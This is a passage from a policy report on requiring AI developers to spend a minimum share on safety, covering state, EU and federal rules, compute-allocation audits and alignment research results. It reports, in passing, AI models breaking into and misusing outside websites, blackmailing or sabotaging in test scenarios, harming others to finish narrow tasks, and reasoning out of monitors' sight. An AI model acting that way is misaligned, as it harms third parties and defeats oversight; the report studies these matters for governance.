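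The table sorts the main measures by whether they demand an amount of spending, adequate resources, a level of protection, or only disclosure.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duty | Kind of duty | Penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Disclosure, plus keeping one's own promises | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
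| New York's RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Disclosure, plus keeping one's own promises | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Level of protection, loosely defined | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
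| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Detailed steps for meeting Article 55 | Adequate resources and a level of protection | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply | Published July 2025 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Safety team, outside auditor, controls, board review | Level of protection that each company sets for itself | None | Signed 29 September 2026, with deadlines in December and January |
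| White House demand for incident reports | AI companies | Report cases in which models misuse outside systems | Disclosure | Unclear | October 2026 |

### California and New York

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats this wording and uses the same revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align the act with California's law.

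The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", which covers a bribed employee as well as a hacker. But the developer only has to describe its practices. The act doesn't require approval by two people, a cap on outgoing traffic or any of RAND's security levels, so a company with modest defences could probably comply by describing them accurately and keeping them in place.

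The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its published framework, so a voluntary spending promise written into one could become a legal duty. If OpenAI had included its 20 percent compute pledge in such a framework, breaking the pledge would have been a violation. But the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, while one percentage point of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is $500 million. Even if a prosecutor could count several violations, the company would save far more by breaking the pledge than it would pay in penalties.

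A company that worries about enforcement can also leave numbers out of its framework or remove them later. New York allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. By making such promises binding, the law may therefore discourage companies from making them.

Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that invented a figure for its safety compute could break this rule, but it could avoid that risk by publishing no figure.

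New York requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Under both laws, the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, these provisions would not require the developer to tell the state until someone got hurt, when it would be too late to do much about the copy.

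The laws are stronger on models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must give the New York regulator a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries stay confidential. This requirement would cover a system like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

New York started preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that doesn't file its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a large company.

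Registered developers must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. This is the only payment the act requires apart from penalties, and it funds supervision rather than safety research.

The act's rulemaking clause could matter more for a spending floor. It lets the new office inside the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to make developers report what share of their compute goes to safety, but it probably couldn't set a minimum share, because the clause covers only reporting and publication. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI, so it could well use this power.

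Illinois has also passed a law, Senate Bill 315, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same convergence on published frameworks more widely, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

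### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause severe harm on a large scale. The act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure.

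These duties require achieving a result rather than just describing it, which makes them stronger than anything in the California or New York laws. They are also vague enough that two engineers could disagree completely about whether a given set of defences is adequate.

The European Commission could fine a developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York. A fine that large could exceed what the company saved by neglecting safety, so the company has a financial reason to comply if it thinks the Commission would actually impose it.

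The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, adds some detail to the EU AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Of all these measures, that chapter comes closest to requiring companies to devote resources to managing risk. A signatory must assign responsibility for managing systemic risk to particular people and bodies inside the company. Its management must then oversee the allocation of resources to them, which must be "appropriate" for the risks from its models. Under the Code, these resources include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute.

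It gives no share for any of these. In the hypothetical firm with 100 units of compute, a regulator couldn't use the Code to show that the 4 units for safety research should be 10. The regulator could ask why the firm thinks 4 is enough, since the AI Act lets the Commission request the information it needs to check compliance. If the team responsible for loss-of-control risks had repeatedly asked for more chips and management had refused, the firm would have trouble calling the allocation appropriate.

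Because the Code ties resources to risk, the duty should grow as models become more dangerous, which a fixed percentage would not do. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how much a company has to spend, and the company makes the first judgement about its own risks.

The wording also covers only the people who manage risks from the company's own models, which leaves out some of the work that supporters of a spending floor most want to fund. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, was studying how to control AI systems that didn't exist yet, and a company could argue that such research falls outside the duty. It could argue the same about research that helps rivals or the public but does little for its present models.

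The Code is more specific about model evaluations. Evaluation teams should have enough compute to run long tests, run tests in parallel and repeat them. The standard is still adequacy, but a regulator could check it fairly easily by asking evaluators whether a lack of chips forced them to cut a test short.

The Code requires signatories to name the attackers their defences are meant to stop, including outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. The Commission could reasonably ask whether Anthropic's ASL-3 standard meets this requirement, since it leaves out sophisticated insiders and the most capable governments. The Code also treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident that a company must report within five days, even if no one has been hurt, which closes the gap in the state laws.

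### Earlier promises to invest

The Code's language on resources had precedents in two voluntary agreements. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society. They did not specify an amount, a share of spending or a date for either promise.

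At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies repeated the promise to invest in security and went slightly further. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry them out, and to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks.

Signatories largely published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, as METR's comparison of twelve of them shows. It is much harder to tell whether they also provided "sufficient resources", because no signatory had to say what it considered sufficient. OpenAI made the Seoul promise in the same month that it disbanded its Superalignment team, whose requests for compute it had reportedly kept refusing. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but a promise of "sufficient resources" commits it to very little unless someone else can dispute its judgement.

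### The White House Accord

AI companies made their latest promise to a government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, companies would have controls to detect problems and would review their own risks. Outside auditors and evaluators would then check them, and each company's board would independently review the auditors' findings. Zuckerberg called this "a start".

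The September agreement had no dates. In early December the companies settled a schedule with the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an auditor from outside, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
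| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

A company could do all of this quite cheaply. The schedule sets no size or budget for the safety team, and most of the signatories already employ people who do this work. Even at a generous $2 million per person, a new team of five would cost $10 million a year. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so it can make them easy to meet.

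The auditors are the most promising part, because a competent outsider with good access could learn a lot about how a company treats safety. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear who would make sure they are competent, a question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who can do them.

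The Accord has no penalties. A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House. It could also get into legal trouble if it falsely told customers or investors that it had kept the commitments, since American law already prohibits that kind of deception. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration is considering turning the agreement into binding regulation. The Accord currently commits companies to less on resources than the Seoul commitments did, but it is firmer about audits and dates.

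### Federal demands without a clear legal basis

The White House has also made demands that are harder to classify. After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had misused government and other websites, the task force told AI companies they must report such incidents.

The reporting demand covers much more than the state laws do. None of the false visa applications caused death, injury or catastrophic damage, so New York's definition of a critical safety incident would almost certainly have excluded them. It would probably also have excluded the more serious break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Regulators need reports of cases like these if they want to learn from small failures before a large one happens.

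The legal basis for the demand is unclear. A White House task force can create a legal duty only under a power that Congress has granted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial production for national defence, to make developers report on large training runs. Congress hasn't passed a general law on reporting AI incidents. The consequences for a company that refused are also unclear, but a developer that sells to the government, or wants its approval for a new model, may find it unwise to refuse.

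In August 2026, the leading developers met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president has in effect created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. It says the administration decides what standards new models must meet, who gets early access, and when companies may release them.

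If that is right, this arrangement may affect spending more than the Accord or the state laws do. A delayed release could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine, so it has a strong reason to pay for whatever safeguards the officials want. But because the rulebook is private, outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards include alignment research, protection against theft, or something else. A later administration could also drop the arrangement without asking Congress.

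An executive order from June 2026 deals more directly with external security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes a passage that calls on the federal government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to harden information systems and protect American intellectual property from theft. The passage leaves developers free to decide how much of their own money to spend on this work.

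### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and describes no minimum for safety spending in any of them. The table also includes California's SB 27, the only one of the four bills that would directly allocate compute.

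| Bill | Main requirement | Nearest thing to a spending rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Checks by independent verification organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | The cost of the checks |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model is released | Whatever it costs to win approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, federal safety standards and liability | A power to limit what goes into developing models |
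| California's SB 27 | A cap on the share of compute used for frontier research | A power for state officials to set a minimum share for safety |

The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating compute at the federal level. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so the center could probably impose a cap like the one Dean and Larsen propose. The center could also require specified levels of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

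The draft's liability rules might also increase spending. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a stronger reason to pay for isolation and monitoring, at least for harms small enough that they could afford the damages. In the July incidents, a company whose database an Anthropic model broke into might have had a claim.

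FRONTIER has changed the most on its way through Congress. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, and that its definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm. That definition might have covered a theft of weights that the state laws miss.

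The draft also relied on audits by organisations that the federal center would license, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The sums involved would again have been small compared with what a large developer spends on compute.

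Six representatives from both parties then introduced the first version of FRONTIER. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill. The revised version, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor, would not override stronger state laws, and neither would MONITOR or the SAFE draft.

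This change matters because a state may be the first to adopt a spending floor. If any of the three federal bills passed in its current form, California could still enact SB 27 and set a minimum share for safety. A developer might then have to satisfy a federal evaluator about its models and also show a California official how it divides its chips.

The political prospects have improved. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Of the three newer bills, however, only the SAFE draft has any Republican support, and that comes from a single backer.

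Timing may be the larger problem. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028. Lifland and colleagues' median estimates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher are in 2027.

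## Could an outsider check how much goes to safety?

An outsider could probably check how many chips a developer has and roughly what kind of work the chips do. But a spending floor depends on checking whether that work is about safety, which is much harder.

The most detailed scheme for such checks is the Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure. Lifland (2026) argued for it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week later. The company logs everything its chips do, sorts and adds up the work, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor then verifies.

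### From the chips to a published figure

The log is a database that records all the compute the company uses. Each entry lists the type of chip, the period, the number of chip-hours, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who is behind it | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
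| Serving customers | The customer's key or login | Model, amount of text, transcript if the company keeps one, and whether the results feed into training |
| The company's own use of its models | An internal key | The same, plus any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner | Model, amount of text, transcript if the company keeps one, and the work it monitors |

Agents now start a lot of the work, but an auditor can use the links between jobs to trace a training run back through several agents to the employee who asked for it.

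In one of Dean and Larsen's sample entries, an employee runs a training script on a collection of web text for 96,000 hours of chip time, which is plainly capability research. Another entry pairs an evaluation script with a set of the practice environments developers use to train models by trial and reward. That could be a safety test or preparation for the next training run, and an auditor would have to read the code to find out.

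The company next converts its chip-hours into a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, because newer chips do more work per hour. The sample training run used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. If each did 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 (an invented ratio), the run would count as 240,000 H100-hours.

The ratio used to convert newer chips into H100 equivalents can change the safety share, because a chip may be twice as fast as an H100 at one task and three times as fast at another. Suppose safety researchers have 100 H100s and other researchers have 900 newer chips. At a ratio of 2, safety has 100 of 1,900 H100 equivalents, or 5.3 percent. At a ratio of 3, it has 100 of 2,800, or 3.6 percent. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation. A law with a spending floor should probably set the ratios itself.

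People and AI systems then sort the work into capability research and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute is idle. The result is a breakdown like the one for Dean and Larsen's hypothetical firm with 100 units of compute.

A caption in Dean and Larsen's blog version includes the 2 units of customer service that the firm reuses for training in the 19 units for customers, but the total reaches 100 only if they are counted separately. Dean and Larsen add them to capability research, which hardly changes the safety share. The firm's 4 units of other research are 5.9 percent of research compute without the reused work and 5.7 percent with it.

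Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the totals, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

That random sample is a strong check on relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in this category really went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects would be a mislabelled one is:

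1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 1 percent did, the chance would be 26 percent for one disclosure, but over 99 percent for a year of them. This assumes that the auditor draws the sample and that readers can recognise capability research from a short description. A company that wanted to cheat would presumably word the descriptions to make that research hard to recognise.

Dean and Larsen also want false figures to have legal consequences. They would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial filings or a regulation with heavier penalties. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, since a company's chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

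### Deciding what counts as safety

The disclosure separates capability research from other research, which is enough to enforce a cap on capability research but not a safety floor. A study of how office workers use chatbots, for example, might advance neither capability nor safety. It would belong in the 4 percent for other research, and a regulator enforcing a floor would have to exclude it from the safety total.

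Even the boundary of capability research is unclear. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, it includes work with any positive effect on capability, but they describe the research outside it as having "minimal" effects, so a project with a small effect could fit either category. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, and think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work classified as non-capability research.

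Instruction training is easy to classify under their rule because it plainly improves the product, but interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, is harder. A researcher might look for the internal pattern that appears when a model is lying, so that a monitor can watch for it. If a colleague uses the same technique to find out why a training run is going badly, the work has improved capability. Nobody can know at the start whether that will happen. Under a strict reading of "any positive effect", an auditor might have to reclassify the work months later, after the company has published its figures.

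Filtering training data can be capability research or safety work, depending on what is removed. Removing duplicates and gibberish makes a model more capable, while removing papers on how to make viruses more dangerous is a guardrail and, if anything, makes the model slightly worse at biology. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among the central examples of capability research without separating the two kinds, probably because one program can do both in a single pass. A company might also claim that a whole training run was safety work because it used filtered data, when only the extra compute for the filter went to safety.

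The table shows how much the rule can matter for the example firm, which uses 68 units of compute for research. It assumes an invented split in which 3 units go to pure safety research, 1 to interpretability, 5 to instruction training and 2 to data filtering, half of it to remove dangerous material.

| Rule | What counts as safety | Units | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect on capability disqualifies the work | Pure safety research | 3 | 4.4% |
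| A minimal effect is acceptable | The above and interpretability | 4 | 5.9% |
| The main purpose decides | The above and filtering of dangerous material | 5 | 7.4% |
| Mixed work counts half | Pure safety research and half of everything mixed | 7 | 10.3% |
| Any benefit to safety is enough | Pure safety research and everything mixed | 11 | 16.2% |

The reported share almost quadruples even though the firm uses its chips in the same way. If the law required at least 10 percent of research compute to go to safety, the firm would break it under three of these rules and comply under the other two. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent leaves out mixed projects, so it follows a fairly strict rule. A rival could use a looser one to report a higher figure while doing less safety work.

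Westover and Sheffield suggest three tests for a definition of capability work. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the definition should hold up when companies try to reframe what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The looser rules do badly on the second test because a company writes its own account of a project's main purpose, and it can usually find a safety purpose for work it wanted to do anyway. Counting mixed work at half is worse, because a developer could add a small safety experiment to a 30-unit training run, call the whole run mixed, and gain 15 units of credit.

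The strict rules are harder to abuse in this way. A regulator could reduce their bias against mixed projects by keeping a short list of approved exceptions, such as filters for dangerous biology, and counting only the extra compute each one needs. Companies would lobby to lengthen the list, so whoever manages it would need to be firm.

### Why safety test scores don't settle it

A regulator can't reliably settle these arguments by counting any project that improves a model's safety test scores as safety research. Richard Ren and colleagues showed the problem with this approach in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared dozens of models on general capability tests and on safety tests, reduced the capability results to one score per model, and checked how closely the results of each safety test followed that score.

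Scores on many safety tests closely followed general capability, so more capable models tended to do better even if nobody had made a special effort on safety. A developer could therefore train a larger model, point to its higher score on such a test, and present ordinary product development as progress on safety. Other tests did not have this problem. For instance, more capable models generally rated as more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

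An auditor could still use test scores by subtracting the gain that capability alone would predict. If models of a certain strength usually gain 8 points on a truthfulness test when they move up to the next level, and a project's model gained 9, the auditor would credit the project with about 1 point. This works only for tests with results from many models. A new method for detecting deception might have no such results, even though a spending floor is meant to fund that kind of research.

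Projects that advance both safety and capability are the hardest to classify, and that overlap also makes a fixed safety share costly in Gan's model.

### Hidden chips and relabelled work

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check that the compute they can see is split the way the company claims, and that there isn't more compute somewhere else.

Dean and Larsen identify seven kinds of attack on their scheme and single out two that a company could carry out without lying outright. It could do the research on outside compute that its own log doesn't record, or it could misclassify capability research as something else. Lifland gives examples of the first. A company might use another developer's model for its research, or have its own public model do research that the company then uses internally. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't using outside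 compute or misclassifying research in these ways, so that doing either would make the disclosure false. They also worry about executives lying and about conspiracies that leadership doesn't know about.

For a safety floor, relabelling is much the greater danger. Suppose the example firm has 4 units of safety research out of 68 and must reach 10 percent. It could get there by relabelling 2.8 units of capability research:

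(4 + 2.8) / 68 = 10%

To get there by hiding compute instead, it would have to conceal 28 units, more than a quarter of all its chips:

4 / (68 − 28) = 10%

To appear to meet a 20 percent cap on capability research, however, the same firm would have to relabel 46 units or hide about 58, and an auditor should notice either.

Counting chips is the most promising part of the audit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that inspectors can measure compute by examining operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Those companies also leave records with suppliers, landlords and electricity companies.

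Cloud providers could be another source of evidence. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies that rent out compute should be legally required to help enforce AI rules. Gan notes that such a provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But it can't easily tell what the work is for, because a team that trains a deceptive model to study deception uses the chips in much the same way as a team training a product. Where a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, the provider isn't independent.

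### What the 6 percent error means

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even then. They based this estimate on an analysis of how companies might attack the system and how auditors could respond, not on trial audits. In the blog version, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the problem urgent.

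An error of that size would be tolerable for a cap on capability research. If it means 6 percent of the company's total compute, or 6 units out of 100, a firm that reported 20 units of capability research might be using 26, still far below the 66 it started with. But the same error could hide a failure to meet a floor on safety research. A firm could report meeting a floor of 10 units while using only 4. The error would matter less with a floor of 25, because a firm that reported 25 units would be using at least 19.

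The auditor can do better than this by concentrating on the safety category. In the example firm, that category contains only a few units of compute, so an auditor could examine every large project in it instead of a sample. Research that the company labels as capability work needs much less attention, since no company would understate its safety work to meet a safety floor.

The volume of records is still a problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, a small sum in this industry and enough to cover about ten minutes of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. The more serious worry was whether METR could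 trust its AI assistants' reports on the other AI's behaviour.

The investigators also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI agreed, but an auditor whose tools depend on the company being audited isn't fully independent. A regulator could avoid this by giving auditors their own computing budget and requiring them to use a different developer's model.

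Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor its compute allocation among other things. Amodei wrote in November that the company had started working with such evaluators. Six companies have promised the White House that they will use auditors, who could also monitor compute allocation if their contracts allow it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a problem for counting chip-hours than for judging whether a model is safe.

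### Checking money

Companies already keep financial accounts that outside accountants examine. If a developer says it paid $5 million for a security test, there should be a contract, an invoice and a payment that the company it hired can confirm. A floor on external security spending has to rely on such records.

Costs that serve several purposes are difficult to check. Suppose a data centre's guards, cameras and locks cost $40 million a year, and the owner would have spent $25 million on them anyway to protect the hardware from ordinary thieves. One accountant could count the full $40 million as spending on protecting model weights, because all of it helps. Another could count only the extra $15 million. A third might count $12 million, because 30 percent of the machines hold weights. All three answers are honest, so the law would have to choose a method. Counting only the extra spending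 best fits the purpose of a spending floor, but someone has to estimate what the company would have spent without the law, and the company will want that estimate to be low.

Compute is an even larger shared cost. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, so its supplier bills don't show how much went to safety. The company has to divide the bill using its own logs, and an auditor who wants to check that division still has to check how the compute was used.

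Money also gives a company an extra way to inflate the figure. If safety researchers use 6 percent of the chip-hours and the company charges them twice the normal internal price, their share of the cost becomes:

(6 × 2) / (94 + 12) ≈ 11%

A minimum set in chip-hours avoids this trick, which is a good reason to measure internal safety in compute, and only external security and salaries in money.

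### Checking staff

An outsider can easily verify a headcount, but a company can easily manipulate it. Payroll records show that an employee exists and how much the company pays them, but not what they work on. If 100 engineers each spend one day a week on safety, the company has the equivalent of 20 full-time safety staff but could report 100. It could also rename a product team as a safety team. Timesheets would help a little, though researchers tend to fill them in from memory. People would also disagree about whether time spent on instruction training counts as safety work, as they would about the compute it uses.

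Staff are more useful as witnesses. Because the log names the owner of each research job, an auditor can pick a large safety project, find the people responsible and ask what they did with the chips. If nobody can explain the results of a project that used thousands of chip-hours, the auditor should look more closely. The auditor could also compare the compute that safety teams asked for with what they received. At OpenAI, the people who knew that the Superalignment team wasn't getting its promised share of compute were those whose requests the company had turned down.

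## Would required spending make AI safer than other rules would?

Even if auditors could check a spending floor perfectly, it would make AI safer only if the extra money and chips produced useful work. A binding standard, liability or compulsory insurance might give more protection. Research from 2026 gives some idea of what more alignment work can achieve, and American health insurance is a real example of companies being required to spend a minimum share.

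### What alignment research has achieved

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude models from resorting to blackmail, as one did in Anthropic's earlier simulations. They measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so. The table shows the average rate for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training. Tokens are the word fragments that models read.

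| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked even though in them a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, while in the tests the AI itself faces a temptation and can act on it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before the training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

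The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies improved the test scores but not the audit results. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

The training itself needed very little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 200 billion weights (an invented figure), 3 million tokens would take:

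6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^18 operations

A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would finish training on the smaller dataset in two and a half hours, and on the 85 million tokens in about three days. Writing the data, testing the models and trying versions that didn't work probably cost far more than the training itself. Extra compute allows more of those attempts, but in this case a better idea had the same effect as 28 times the data.

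Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the most obvious method didn't carry over to new situations.

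Anthropic has used the better methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5, a later model, still broke into real systems during tests, partly because it would do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described that tendency in its published reports on earlier models but hadn't fixed it.

Success with one model may not transfer to another either. OpenAI reported broad improvements from rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough and that the newer models had less room to improve.

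Safety methods can also stop working as models change. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore have to keep paying for new methods to maintain the protection they have. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

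### Whether there are enough people

Good researchers are scarce. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on taking models apart to see how they work. *Other interpretability*, from the same survey, adds 30 to 60 who study the inside of models in other ways. An extra $1 billion a year would pay for 500 people at $2 million each, roughly two to four times the number in both groups combined.

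There is little public evidence on how much money outside groups could use well. FAR.AI relied on commitments of about $30 million for its plan to double its research staff and for some other work. Spending $1 billion that way would take more than 30 similar expansions, and there may not be that many groups with managers able to double their staff.

Newcomers can contribute fairly quickly if experienced people guide them. Li and Wichers were on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kutasov was one of their advisers. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), they and their colleagues trained models on documents discussing the rules the models should follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents described. Such programmes can increase the number of researchers, but advisers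 like Kutasov have limited time.

If the required minimum were set in compute, companies could give safety researchers more compute faster than they could hire more researchers. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 25 percent without hiring anyone, each safety researcher would have about four times as much compute. Whether they could use it well depends partly on how much of the work AI can do.

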